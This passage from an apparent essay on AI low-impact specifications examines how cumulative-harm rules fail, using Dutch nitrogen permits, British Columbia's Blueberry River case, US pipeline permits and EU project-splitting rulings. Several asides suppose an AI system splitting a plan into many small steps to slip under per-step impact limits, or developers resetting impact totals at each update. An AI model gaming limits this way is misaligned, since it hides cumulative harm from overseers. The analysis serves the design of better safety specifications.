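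In another dispute, the percentage of disturbed land depended on the size of the map squares. The cartographer divided the claim area into squares of five by five kilometres and found a well, pipeline or exploration line in 90.8 percent of them. An expert for the province used smaller squares and got 56.4 percent, and she agreed in court that both results were correct. Larger squares produce a higher figure because a single well marks the whole square as disturbed. The same thing could happen in an AI specification that measures impact with coarse variables. If its designers do not fix the resolution in advance, people with different interests can calculate very different impacts from the same facts.

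### Why separate permits never showed the total

Oil and gas extraction and logging were the main potential sources of environmental impact in the region, but the province's assessment rules did not list them. The group West Coast Environmental Law (2019) pointed out that no logging or upstream oil and gas extraction project, whatever its size, would automatically trigger an environmental assessment. These projects needed permits, but they went through the procedure designed to study their wider effects only if a minister ordered it.

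No single office could easily have calculated the total, because different government departments held the records on forestry and on oil and gas, and they stored and updated their data differently. Someone who wanted to know how many roads the north-east had would have had to search every dataset, without knowing whether any were missing or whether some roads appeared twice.

The joint planning group postponed its other work until it had a map that everyone trusted. Around 2017 the province hired a consulting firm, which spent about a year combining the records. A full analysis of cumulative effects was supposed to follow by March 2021, but in late 2020 the province still described it as ongoing. AI developers who shared an effect budget would need a similar common record and common counting rules, preferably before the damage starts.

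When Blueberry used the joint data in court, the province called the resulting maps unreliable. Justice Burke rejected that claim, partly because the province's witnesses trusted the data and one called it the best available. The province also relied on much of the same information to manage forests and regulate drilling.

Lack of information was only part of the problem. In *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation*, Blueberry's lawyer, Giltrow (2022), wrote that the nation had been raising the alarm for more than 20 years. The judge found that the province had known of these concerns for at least a decade. When Blueberry sent the 2016 atlas, officials acknowledged receiving it and noted how much work it must have involved, but did not respond to its contents.

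Justice Burke concluded that the province had no "appropriate, enforceable way" to assess the cumulative impact on treaty rights or take those rights into account. Officials had discretion over individual decisions, and their procedures did not give enough weight to the cumulative impact. West Coast Environmental Law (2021) summarised the failings as "fragmentation, lack of accountability, unenforceability and delay". Better mapping of the damage would have fixed only some of these. An official who saw that 85 percent of the area was disturbed could still have approved the next well, because no rule made that figure a reason to refuse.

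### The remedy and the 2023 agreements

The court declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringe Blueberry's treaty rights. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* reports that the judge suspended this declaration for six months and left existing approvals in place. MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case* adds that she ordered the two sides to negotiate timely and enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative impacts.

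*Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) quotes the judgment's central finding that the province had allowed cumulative impacts to "meaningfully diminish" the exercise of treaty rights. The judgment set no maximum percentage of disturbed land. Its test was vaguer than any of the numerical thresholds in the ten assessments, yet it restricted future permits, while those thresholds had not even produced a finding of significance.

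The difference probably lies in who applied the test. Consultants working for the developer decided whether an exceedance mattered in the assessments, whereas in *Yahey* the people who bore the damage held a constitutional right, and an independent judge decided whether the province had infringed it. These cases suggest that designers of AI specifications, who tend to concentrate on making a limit precise, should give at least as much attention to who can enforce it.

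Even this enforcement came very late. By the time the court could restrict new permits, most of the territory was already close to an industrial site. Few harms have a claimant so well placed to sue. It is unclear who could have brought the same case if the damage had fallen on a species that nobody hunted.

The province then reached agreements with Blueberry River and other First Nations. Mondaq Canada described them in March 2023 as reopening land to development while minimising new disturbances. The agreements therefore allowed industrial activity to continue, and the question became how much more disturbance to permit.

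A restriction on new disturbance is not necessarily an effect budget. Suppose the parties allow ten square kilometres of new disturbance a year and restore four. The disturbed area still grows by six square kilometres a year, or 120 over 20 years. They would have to restore at least as much as they disturb to stop the growth, and more than that to undo past damage.

This calculation also assumes that restored land is as good as undisturbed land, which is doubtful. Petr Komers, an environmental consultant in Alberta, told National Observer that he knew of no case on land where restoration had demonstrably returned an ecosystem to its earlier condition. In the oil sands, he said, areas that once had 150 to 200 plant species might have 15 or 20 after reclamation. If he is right, a budget that treats a restored hectare as fully recovered would let the forest keep deteriorating while the recorded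 total stayed the same.

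## Minimum values and distance cut-offs in Dutch nitrogen permits

In 2015 the Netherlands set up a system of effect budgets for nitrogen pollution. It collapsed four years later because the government had credited the budgets with reductions that had not happened yet. Since then, officials have had to judge projects one by one, using a computer model that ignores effects more than 25 kilometres from the source and counts very small amounts as zero. A world model for an AI system would probably need similar cut-offs, and Dutch scientists and judges have debated the ones in their model in unusual detail.

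### Nitrogen and the Habitats Directive

Ammonia rises from manure and urine, while traffic and industry emit nitrogen oxides. Both settle on soil and plants, a process called *nitrogen deposition*. The nitrogen acidifies and fertilises the soil, which harms bogs and similar habitats because their plants are adapted to very little nitrogen. According to *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, Uylenburg's presentation on the court case that ended the 2015 system, Dutch emissions are about four times the EU average and agriculture causes 61 percent of them.

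Dutch rules measure deposition in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year (hereafter "mol"). One mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. Schaap, Kranenburg and colleagues (2025) compared five models in *National scale modelling of nitrogen deposition in the Netherlands* and found an average deposition of 1,476 mol across the country, or about 21 kilograms per hectare per year.

Each habitat type has a *critical load*, the level of deposition above which it is at risk of damage. The critical load is around 400 mol for very sensitive types, according to PBL (2025), the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The risk grows as deposition rises further above this level, though damage is not certain. In 2018, deposition was too high in 118 of the country's 162 Natura 2000 sites, the reserves protected under EU law.

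Under the EU's Habitats Directive, an authority first asks whether a project could have a significant effect on one of these sites, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". If objective evidence cannot rule this out, the project needs an *appropriate assessment*. The authority may then approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. An exception allows projects of overriding public interest that have no alternative, but the state must compensate for the damage.

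Unlike the US National Environmental Policy Act, this test can forbid a project, so it is much closer to a low-impact clause. Doubts about a model also count against the project under this test, whereas the assessors in British Columbia used such doubts to dismiss predicted problems. The verifier of a guaranteed-safe AI would likewise count uncertainty against a policy.

### The 2015 programme

The Programma Aanpak Stikstof, or PAS, began in July 2015 and was supposed to run for six years. For each overloaded site it set a "room for deposition", the total that new activities could add during that period. Livestock farms could use 60 percent of their share at once and the rest after three years, while roads and industry could use all of theirs immediately. One assessment covered the whole programme, so individual projects no longer needed their own.

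The rules for a project depended on its calculated deposition, as Kokott (2018), in *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu*, explained in her advice to the EU court:

| Deposition (mol) | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | None |
| 0.05 to 1 | No permit, but a notification in some cases |
| Above 1 | A permit, with a share of the site's room for any increase |

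The room came partly from reductions that the government expected from cleaner stables, different animal feed and better ways of spreading manure. It calculated that these measures would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but counted only 6.4 kilotonnes to leave a safety margin. The assessment also relied on restoration work in the reserves, such as changes to water management, and on a general decline in nitrogen that officials expected anyway.

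An environmental group challenged six farm permits near raised bogs in the southern Netherlands. The case went to the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest Dutch court for such disputes, which asked the EU court for guidance in 2017. An expert report had already found it uncertain which measures the authorities would carry out, when, and how well those measures would work.

The EU court answered on November 7, 2018. It had no objection in principle to assessing many projects together, and noted that this makes it easier to examine their cumulative effects. But the joint assessment had to meet the same standard of certainty for each project. As Uylenburg summarises the ruling, a reduction counts only if its benefits are certain at the time of the assessment. In general, the measure must already be in place and must take effect before the project does any harm. The state also could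 not count measures it needed anyway to conserve a site as compensation for new pollution.

Counting only about half of the forecast reduction did not solve this problem. That safety margin would have been enough if the measures had worked half as well as expected, but farms could expand as soon as they had permission, and nobody could be sure that even half of the reduction would come in time.

On May 29, 2019, the Raad van State ruled that the programme could no longer serve as a basis for permits. It also rejected the exemptions for small projects, because the authorities could grant them only after properly assessing the total deposition from all exempt projects.

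Farmers below the 1 mol threshold had only needed to notify the authorities, so when the exemption ended, even those who had followed the rules were left without a valid permit. A bill to legalise such projects was still under discussion in March 2025, almost six years after the ruling. Other projects could no longer use the shared assessment to support their permits, and each now needed its own.

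The EU court's rule would have disallowed many of the unbuilt remedies in Singh and colleagues' sample of impact statements. An AI specification could easily adopt the same rule by giving developers no credit towards an impact limit for a monitoring tool or safeguard until it is working.

### The distance cut-off

Dutch law has prescribed a calculation tool called AERIUS Calculator since 2015. It divides protected nature into one-hectare hexagons and estimates how much nitrogen a farm, factory or road will add to each. The estimate accounts for the size and type of the source, its distance from the reserve, the weather and the roughness of the terrain. Doubling the emissions doubles the deposition on every hexagon.

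This is a narrow world model in the sense used for guaranteed-safe AI. A permit covers only the effects within the model's limits, so moving a limit can change the legal outcome without changing anything in the nature reserve.

The tool originally stopped calculating after 5 kilometres for road traffic but had no distance limit for farms and factories. In 2020 a government advisory committee chaired by Leen Hordijk called this difference indefensible. On January 20, 2021, the Raad van State ruled that the government had not adequately justified the 5-kilometre limit, and it refused to apply an older rule with a 3-kilometre limit. The case concerned the ViA15, a project to extend one motorway and widen parts of another.

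After opponents of a motorway won a ruling against the shorter cut-off for roads, the cabinet set a limit of 25 kilometres for every source. This was five times the previous limit for roads. For farms and factories it was a relaxation, because their deposition beyond 25 kilometres had previously counted.

The Raad van State (2023) accepted the new limit on April 5, 2023. The minister had relied on reports from two research institutes and an expert opinion, which supported the conclusion that the model gives reliable results for a single source only up to 25 kilometres. Beyond that distance, its results may be wrong by more than a factor of two, and nobody can reasonably attribute the calculated deposition on a particular hectare to a particular project.

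The nitrogen still lands. The court answered that it forms part of the country's total deposition, and that other parts of the Directive oblige the state to stop this total from damaging the reserves. But opponents of a project can't use a permit case to argue that the state is neglecting that duty.

The US Supreme Court relied on other agencies in a similar way in *Seven County*, but the Dutch version is better supported because the Directive imposes the duty on the state. It is less clear whether the state fulfils that duty. In January 2025 a court in The Hague had to order the government to meet its own target of bringing half of the nitrogen-sensitive area below the critical load by the end of 2030.

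How much deposition the cut-off leaves out depends on how far nitrogen travels. The amount can be large even if each distant hectare receives very little, because there are so many of them. The ring between 25 and 100 kilometres from a farm covers

**π × (100² − 25²) ≈ 29,450 km²**

which is 15 times the area within 25 kilometres. Suppose a farm adds an average of 0.3 mol per hectare inside the limit and 0.02 mol in the ring. Both areas then receive about 59,000 mol, or 825 kilograms of nitrogen, so the calculation would miss half of the total within 100 kilometres.

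These averages are invented, and estimates of the real ones differ between models. Schaap and colleagues found that nitrogen travels less far in the model behind the Dutch tool than in two others used in the Netherlands. The tool's model attributes 66 percent of Dutch deposition to Dutch sources, compared with 53 percent in the other two. If the other two are right, more of each farm's nitrogen probably lands beyond the cut-off than the tool's model would predict. A developer estimating how much an AI's world model leaves out would have the same difficulty, because the model is a poor guide to what happens where it is least reliable.

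The limit also affects which sources get attention. In *Peer review door Annemarie van Wezel nav vragenlijst expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens*, her review of the later proposal for a higher minimum value, Van Wezel objected that permit rules concentrate on activities within 25 kilometres of a reserve. Many sources outside that zone add to the "nitrogen blanket" over the whole country.

### A minimum value set by computing time

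The second limit is the minimum value. If a project's calculated deposition on a hexagon is below 0.005 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year (70 milligrams), the tool records it as zero. The tool rounds results at or just above this level up to 0.01 mol, so official documents often give 0.01 mol as the minimum value.

The number reflects computing limits rather than ecology. According to *Peerreview expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens* (2024), from the national institute for public health and the environment (RIVM), the agriculture ministry chose it after the 2015 programme was struck down because it was the lowest value at which the tool could still finish its calculations in an acceptable time. RIVM adds that the minimum was kept as low as possible so that permits would not add nitrogen to overloaded reserves and then fail in court.

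The ministry set the legal minimum as close to zero as computing time allowed, which made it almost harmless. Even if 500 projects each added just under 0.005 mol to the same hectare, the unrecorded total would stay below 2.5 mol.

The disadvantage is that the tool calculates amounts far smaller than anyone can check. The Hordijk committee concluded in 2020 that the uncertainty in the calculations was many times larger than 0.005 mol and that the tool was not fit for deciding permits. The committee still recommended keeping a strict limit for the time being, because otherwise many small emissions could add up to a large increase.

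### Petersen's case for 1 mol

The agriculture ministry later asked Arthur Petersen, an expert on uncertainty in scientific models, what the minimum should be. In *Expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities*, Petersen (2025) proposed 1 mol, 200 times the existing value.

Petersen starts from the smallest amount of deposition that can be detected. Researchers cannot directly measure one project's deposition on a reserve, so they estimate this limit from the sensitivity of air measurements. Published estimates include 35 mol from Germany, 20 from RIVM and 6 to 12 from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. A later TNO calculation gave 9.3. Petersen treats all of these as roughly 10 mol because he thinks the limit cannot be known more precisely than to the nearest power of ten.

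He then divides by ten, because instruments will improve and he wants a minimum that the detection limit is unlikely to fall below for many years. He argues that below 1 mol, nobody can distinguish a project's deposition from zero with enough confidence or establish a causal link to that project. A result of 0.3 mol is therefore "false certainty", and officials should round it to zero.

Petersen is right that 0.005 mol has no scientific basis, and RIVM and TNO agree. His comparison with the 25-kilometre limit is also reasonable, because the Raad van State accepted that limit on the grounds that results beyond it were too unreliable to attribute to one source.

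PBL judged his case to be somewhere between reasonably well and well argued, though it wanted better support for dividing by ten. It also gave a practical reason for a minimum. Even after extreme cuts in emissions, a project would almost always have some overloaded patch of sensitive nature within 25 kilometres. Without a minimum, small building projects would need elaborate paperwork indefinitely, although the whole construction sector causes only about 1 percent of deposition. PBL compared this with climate policy, which can reduce national emissions without requiring a permit for every car journey.

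### Detection and harm

The main objection is that an undetectable amount can still do harm, because a detection limit depends on the available instruments and not on how nitrogen affects a bog. RIVM points out that better instruments would lower Petersen's limit even if nothing had changed in the reserve. In its view, using a detection limit as a minimum value is a policy choice that does not follow from science alone.

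Petersen had also argued in an earlier draft that a small chance of a small effect is a negligible risk. RIVM replied that the chance is not small, because adding a source of nitrogen certainly adds deposition and only the amount is uncertain. Leaving out small contributions therefore always makes the total too low.

The model's uncertainty is proportionally about the same for large and small sources, which supports RIVM on this point. If a calculated 0.9 mol could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true value lies between 0.3 and 2.7 mol. That range excludes zero, so rounding to zero replaces an uncertain estimate with one that is almost certainly wrong.

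Van Wezel makes the ecological version of the argument, that the risk to a reserve comes from the accumulated deposition of many sources, which she calls "something from nothing". She would rather not use the tool for individual permits at all, and prefers general emission cuts with separate attention to the very largest sources. This would make the dispute over the minimum irrelevant.

Petersen answers that accumulation is irrelevant to judging a single project, because if science cannot attribute any deposition to the project, there is nothing to add up. The small amounts remain in the national totals, and the state must deal with them there. This is coherent as an account of what one can prove about one farm. But the Directive covers the effect of a project "in combination with" others, and a farm still contributes to a harmful total even if nobody can measure its share separately. Petersen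 explicitly left the law out of his opinion, so he did not have to reconcile his argument with the Directive.

### The sum of many zeros

Suppose 500 sources each add 0.9 mol to the same hectare of bog, and the minimum is 1 mol. The true increase is

**500 × 0.9 = 450 mol**

while the permit calculations record

**500 × 0 = 0 mol**

The bog receives an extra 6.3 kilograms (450 mol) of nitrogen a year, more than the entire critical load of a very sensitive habitat, yet no permit shows an effect. Instruments could easily detect an increase of that size, but by then all 500 sources would be operating.

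The total is also more certain than its parts. Suppose each calculated 0.9 mol has a typical error of 0.9 mol, so that each result on its own is nearly useless. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is

**0.9 × √500 ≈ 20 mol**

and the estimate for the total is 450 mol, give or take about 20. Rounding each contribution to zero first throws away this information. The calculation is optimistic, because an error in the model's assumption about how far nitrogen travels would affect all 500 results together and would not cancel. Even so, an error shared by all the sources would have to be enormous to turn 450 mol into nothing.

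The example is deliberately extreme. Deposition falls with distance, so 500 sources are unlikely to each add close to the maximum to the same hectare, and many small projects would add far less than 0.9 mol. PBL's figure of 1 percent for construction corresponds to about 15 mol on an average hectare. But livestock farms could use the same minimum, and PBL expects that a minimum of 1 mol would let deposition rise in some places, or at least fall more slowly.

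The rounding method also affects how much pollution the rules allow to go unrecorded. Petersen mentions that officials could apply his limit as 0.995, 0.95 or 0.5 mol, depending on how many decimals they keep. At 0.5 mol, a source of 0.9 mol would count as 1, and the largest possible unrecorded total would be about half what it is under the other two limits.

More generally, if n sources can each add just under the minimum m, the hidden total can approach n × m. To keep it below some acceptable amount B, the minimum must satisfy

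**m ≤ B / n**

For a hectare that could safely take another 5 mol, with up to 500 sources nearby, this gives 0.01 mol. For a hectare already over its critical load, B is arguably zero, so no minimum above zero is safe unless reductions elsewhere make room. Most Dutch reserves contain such hectares, which is why the argument has been hard to settle.

The formula includes neither the detection limit nor the model's accuracy. In setting a minimum value for an AI system, too, the number of actions matters more than the smallest effect that the developer's monitoring can detect. For the same acceptable total, a system that takes a million actions would need a minimum 2,000 times lower than one that takes 500, even if nobody deliberately splits an action to get under the minimum.

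PBL proposes a way to keep a minimum value while still tracking total deposition. Officials would not attribute very small amounts to individual projects, but would record everything the minimum exempts. The model would still calculate all deposition, including small amounts and deposition beyond 25 kilometres. PBL also suggests calling the minimum a "detection limit" or "attribution limit", so that nobody mistakes it for a limit on what the model can calculate.

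This would work well for AI systems because keeping a complete log takes few resources. Small actions could go ahead without individual proof, but their calculated effects would still count, unrounded, towards an effect budget. The record would also prevent small effects from being absorbed into a shifting baseline. But it is only useful if somebody has to act when the total gets too high.

### The legal advice of May 2025

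Before adopting Petersen's number, the government asked the advisory division of the Raad van State whether it would withstand a legal challenge. The Raad van State (2025) replied on May 23 that this was far from certain. It repeated the central objection that deposition too small to measure still exists and can be estimated, but took no position on the atmospheric science.

Much of the advice concerns the legal difference between a minimum value and a threshold. A minimum value is supposed to follow from what science can establish, so authorities need not assess the combined effect of the projects below it. A threshold is a policy choice to exempt small projects. Since the 2018 and 2019 rulings, the government may use a threshold only if it has first assessed the total deposition from all exempt projects and any protective measures it relies on are already in place.

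The 2015 programme exempted projects up to a threshold of 1 mol. Petersen's minimum is also 1 mol, which he says is pure coincidence, and his derivation does not depend on the old figure. But a farm adding 0.9 mol would be treated much the same in practice, and calling the figure a minimum instead of a threshold would remove the duty that the old programme failed to meet. The Raad van State warned that judges might treat the minimum as a threshold despite its name.

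It also doubted that the 25-kilometre ruling would help. The uncertainties at long distances differ in kind from those in a small result near the source, so accepting a distance cut-off does not justify a minimum value. An authority would still have to show, for the particular reserve, that small projects could not cause significant harm alone or together. This would be hardest for reserves that already receive too much nitrogen.

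According to the advice, a limit would be defensible only after the government had put in place a robust, credible and effective package of measures to restore nature. In terms of the formula, the government has to create some room B before it can share it out.

### Germany's limit

Germany applies the same Directive with a much higher cut-off. Bleeker, Geupel and colleagues (2026), in *Atmospheric nitrogen deposition and exceedance of critical loads*, report a cut-off of 0.3 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare per year for Natura 2000 sites, or about 21 mol. That is 2,100 times the rounded Dutch minimum of 0.01 mol. German experts estimated the smallest measurable amount at 35 mol and lowered it to 21 for safety. Ireland also uses 21 mol.

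Twenty sources of 20 mol each would all fall below the German limit but together add 400 mol to a hectare. For ecosystems outside Natura 2000, the cut-off is 5 kilograms, or about 357 mol, so a single source just below it could account for most of the critical load of a very sensitive habitat. Several German courts have found this too lenient for those ecosystems that national law protects, and the state of Brandenburg now applies the 0.3-kilogram limit to them.

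Petersen supports his proposal by citing the German and Irish limits, which show that regulators in other EU countries base limits on detection and that 1 mol would be strict by comparison. The use of these limits is weaker evidence that they are safe, since a country can apply a rule for years without checking whether many small sources have together damaged a reserve. TNO also concluded in 2024 that the neighbouring countries' limits were not based purely on science.

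Both countries have to exclude reasonable scientific doubt about harm, yet the smallest effect that counts differs between them by a factor of about two thousand. A strict general clause therefore cannot be relied on to determine its own details. Two AI developers could adopt the same low-impact clause and differ just as much, unless the clause also specified the minimum value or the method for calculating it.

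### The cabinet's plans for 2027

The Dutch cabinet decided to introduce a higher minimum anyway, together with a large reduction programme. On June 26, 2026, it announced that small emissions should be possible again by the end of 2027, as Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet* (2026) reported. The package included a €20 billion nitrogen fund and zones around reserves where farming must become less intensive. If the 2035 emission targets are missed, the cabinet would cut production rights for all farmers. PBL's *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026) judged that the package could bring the target for agriculture within reach, but only if far-reaching reforms succeed, and that some farms could not afford the changes.

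On November 3 the cabinet sent parliament a bill and moved the start of the new minimum forward to July 1, 2027. The cabinet expects the minimum to help housing projects and many of the farmers who had only notified the authorities under the 2015 programme. The bill would also replace the legal targets based on critical loads with emission targets for agriculture, industry and transport. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the government's announcement, calls the critical load a "moving target" and argues that each sector has more control over its emissions.

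There is a good case for this change, because a fixed number of kilotonnes for agriculture includes every small farm's emissions, whether or not its permit records any deposition. It would thus limit the total that the minimum value leaves uncounted. But a national total does not determine where the nitrogen lands, and emissions could fall overall while a cluster of new farms overloaded one bog. The cabinet therefore also plans special rules for the zones and "control measures" against unwanted regional increases in deposition.

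According to Rijksoverheid, the new minimum can take effect only after the targets and the package of measures have been definitively adopted and the rules for the zones and the control measures have legal force. Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (November 20, 2026) describes three "hard conditions" that the cabinet has to meet in time.

These conditions mostly concern adopting measures, whereas the 2018 ruling concerned carrying them out. The first check on whether emissions are on course is due in early 2028, and provinces have until September 2028 to submit their own plans for the zones. Both dates fall after the minimum is supposed to take effect. EenVandaag's *Stikstofwet gepresenteerd* (2026) reports that the provinces received a similar task a few years ago, which led to resentment over money and space. If judges treat the new minimum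 as a threshold, they will probably ask which reductions have already happened, as they did with the 2015 programme.

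## Splitting projects to stay under a limit in US and EU law

Small effects can add up to a large uncounted total even when nobody is trying to exploit the cut-off, as with nitrogen in the Netherlands. A cut-off also gives developers a reason to split projects. Section 404(e) of the US Clean Water Act could help prevent this because it limits the total effect as well as the effect of each part, but the agency that applies it has set an acreage limit only for the parts and left the total to judgment.

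### A low-impact clause in the Clean Water Act

Anyone putting soil, rock or dredged material into federally protected rivers or wetlands needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps reviews each project before issuing an individual permit. Under section 404(e), it can also issue *general permits*, which approve a whole category of activities in advance for up to five years. The activities must be similar, cause only minimal environmental harm "when performed separately", and have only a minimal cumulative effect.

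This is a low-impact clause in nearly the same sense as the AI version. It covers harmful effects in general, including unlisted ones, and tests the effects of activities both individually and combined. But an activity that fails the test can still go ahead if it passes an individual review, so the clause works as a screening rule.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) put 57 nationwide general permits into effect on March 15, 2026. In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notification under such a permit and 253 days for a standard individual permit. The Corps argues that the time saved encourages developers to reduce their damage until they qualify. This is plausible, but a developer can also qualify without reducing the damage if the rules count it in smaller pieces.

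The Corps interprets "cumulative" narrowly, adding up only the effects of all activities under one nationwide permit, in one region, while that permit is in force. A road and a pipeline that cross the same stream under different permits therefore count towards different totals, and each total resets to zero when the Corps reissues the permits. An AI developer who reset the impact total at every software update would create the same gap. District engineers also choose the region, which can be a single lake or a whole state, so they have the same freedom over scale that assessors used in British Columbia.

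### Half an acre at every crossing

Nationwide Permit 12 covers oil and gas pipelines. It limits the loss of protected waters to half an acre, but each "separate and distant" crossing can qualify for its own authorisation. The US Army Corps of Engineers traces this practice to 1991, and Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) confirms that it continues for pipelines.

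Suppose a 200-mile pipeline crosses water 400 times and destroys 0.09 acres at each crossing. The total loss is

**400 × 0.09 = 36 acres**

or 72 times the limit, although no crossing uses even a fifth of it. The developer might not have to notify the Corps either. According to the Federal Register (2026), the duty to notify applies to losses above a tenth of an acre and to most new pipelines longer than 250 miles. Other rules, such as those on endangered species, may still require notice. In most cases, a developer who gives notice can start work if the Corps does not respond within 45 days.

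The Corps says that the half-acre limit, together with notification and the permit's other conditions, keeps effects minimal individually and cumulatively. But a limit on each crossing does not limit the total unless someone also limits the number of crossings. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects that Permit 12 limits neither the number of crossings nor the total acreage for a whole pipeline.

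In 2026, the Corps added data centres by name to another nationwide permit, which also has a half-acre limit and always requires developers to give notice. A data centre that destroyed 0.6 acres of wetland at one site would exceed that limit, while the pipeline in the example could destroy 36 acres without exceeding the limit in its permit.

The number of crossings in the example is realistic. The planned South System Expansion 4 gas pipeline would cross about 1,342 bodies of water in Mississippi, Alabama and Georgia. The Mississippi Crossing pipeline, which connects to it, would cross another 869. If every crossing caused the maximum allowed loss, the two pipelines together would destroy about 1,100 acres.

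Actual losses would probably be much lower. The Corps points out that many pipeline impacts are temporary, because builders have to restore the ground to its earlier level after burying the pipe. The environmental groups reply that construction can still kill mussels, smother fish eggs and remove wetland forest.

There is also a reasonable case for counting crossings separately. Damage to a river in Georgia does not harm a distant river in Mississippi, so a total for the whole pipeline may not describe the harm to either. But 30 crossings of streams that feed the same river do affect a shared resource. The river system is therefore probably a better unit than the crossing or the pipeline. District engineers can decide to count nearby crossings together, but only if they know about them.

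### A total that nobody has to track

The Corps expects developers to use Permit 12 about 18,500 times over five years. The Center for Biological Diversity puts the area affected at about 1,500 acres, but Alabama Rivers Alliance's *Complaint* (2026), from a second lawsuit, puts it at 7,500. Both groups attribute their figures to the Corps. The larger figure is five times the smaller, so the smaller is probably annual. If so, the average use affects about 0.4 acres, compared with about 0.03 acres for the nationwide permit on boat ramps.

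These are forecasts of use, and they include temporary damage, so they don't measure how much wetland the country has lost. The Corps told commenters that section 404(e) does not require it to track every activity under the nationwide permits. That may be legally right, but the cumulative test is hard to enforce without a recorded total to compare with the limit.

Alabama Rivers Alliance also alleges that the Corps admitted it lacked the data for a full assessment and left part of the cumulative analysis to its regional offices. Those offices do not receive notice of every crossing, so that part of the analysis may not be done at either level, much as happened in the reviews before the Macondo blowout. Alabama Rivers Alliance further alleges that the Corps compared the permit's effects with those of all other human activity. If it did, the comparison is not very informative, because the effects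 of almost any single permit look minimal on that scale.

General permits also weaken the Environmental Protection Agency's check on the Corps. The agency can veto the Corps' permits, but *The Case for Vetoing General Permits under Section 404(c)* (Gerrish, 2023) argues that the growing use of nationwide permits has upset the balance between the two agencies.

### Lawsuits that outlast the permits

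In 2020 a federal court in Montana ruled that the Corps had unlawfully issued the 2017 version of Permit 12 because it had not consulted the federal wildlife agencies about the permit as a whole. The Endangered Species Act requires that consultation. The Corps had argued that the permit by itself had no effect on protected species, because any pipeline that might affect them would get its own consultation.

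The court answered that a review of the whole programme "provides the only way to avoid piecemeal destruction of species and habitat". This is the right answer to the Corps' argument, which has the same weakness as the reasoning in *Kleppe*. The court did not decide whether the permit also broke the Clean Water Act's limit on cumulative effects.

The Corps issued a new version in January 2021 and again concluded that it had no effect on protected species. Environmental groups sued that May but dropped the case in April 2026 because the 2026 permits had replaced the ones they were challenging. *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits* (2026) describes the new set as having no major changes from 2021.

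Two coalitions filed new lawsuits in July 2026. If these take as long as the previous case, the 2026 permits will expire before the court rules. A developer who regularly released new versions of an AI system could escape review in the same way if each challenge applied to only one version.

### Small projects on Irish bogs

EU law addresses project splitting through its rules on thresholds. A 1985 directive requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects because of their nature, size or location. For some types of project, national governments can set thresholds for when an assessment is needed. Ireland's thresholds depended only on area, and in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether they were lawful.

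| Activity | Threshold | What the European Commission said had escaped assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | Every project, although at least 49 companies produced peat |
| New forests | 70 hectares | Neighbouring plantations on a protected bog |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares | 59 sites in the Burren, an area of rare limestone pavement |
| Farming of uncultivated land | 100 hectares | Sheep grazing on 60,000 hectares of degraded land |

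The forestry threshold already included a rule against splitting. It counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But several developers could still plant an entire bog if each stayed below 70 hectares.

Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved anyone was abusing the thresholds. The Burren figures partly support this objection. The 59 sites covered 256 hectares, an average of about 4.3 each. A farmer trying to stay below 100 hectares would have no reason to stop at 4.3, so most of these sites were probably small farm improvements. Ireland also argued that 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of 30,000. The court was not persuaded, and noted that the clearance had destroyed limestone pavement, vegetation and archaeological remains.

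The court held that the Commission did not need to prove abuse or wait for damage. A government may not set a threshold that in practice exempts all projects of one type, unless all the exempt projects, "viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. It must also make sure that developers cannot get round the directive by splitting projects. Ireland's thresholds for peat, forestry and land reclamation failed this test. They also failed because they ignored the projects' nature and location, and even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place.

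This is a better rule for an AI specification than a ban on deliberate splitting. An AI system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may choose one with many small steps simply because the limit applies to each step. It would be hard to establish whether the system intended to evade the limit, and the damage would be the same either way. Designers would instead have to show, under the court's approach, that everything below the threshold is harmless in total.

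The Commission lost the part of the case about sheep because it had not shown that sheep farming was a "project" under the directive. The court accepted that the farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but farmers had added animals gradually, often on shared land. A clause that adds up the effects of separate projects can therefore miss an activity that grows continuously, even one that covers far more land than all the projects together.

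### Madrid's ring road in fifteen parts

Madrid is a clearer case of splitting because the city was rebuilding one road. The CJEU described the works as covering "virtually the whole" of the M-30 ring road. According to Kyriazopoulou (2016), in *ECJ Cases, part 2*, they included putting long sections underground, and the city approved several of the projects in January 2005. There were 15 sub-projects, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law.

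The environmental group Ecologistas en Acción challenged the lack of an assessment. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* reports that the court confirmed that the directive covers urban roads and that authorities cannot exempt them by splitting the work. The city may have divided such a large job for ordinary reasons, such as giving sections to different contractors. That would justify separate contracts, but the road's environmental effects would still have to be judged together.

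The ruling set a useful precedent, but it came when the road was almost complete and did little for people living near the M-30. An earlier article, Transport & Environment's *EIA for urban roads*, reported that an adviser's opinion to the court had held up work on the northern section, but the southern section had been finished for more than a year.

### Indian mines just below five hectares

Court cases show that developers can split projects, but not how often they do. Some of the best evidence on this comes from India, which made its environmental clearance process more demanding in September 2006. Mines smaller than five hectares did not need clearance until a Supreme Court ruling in 2012.

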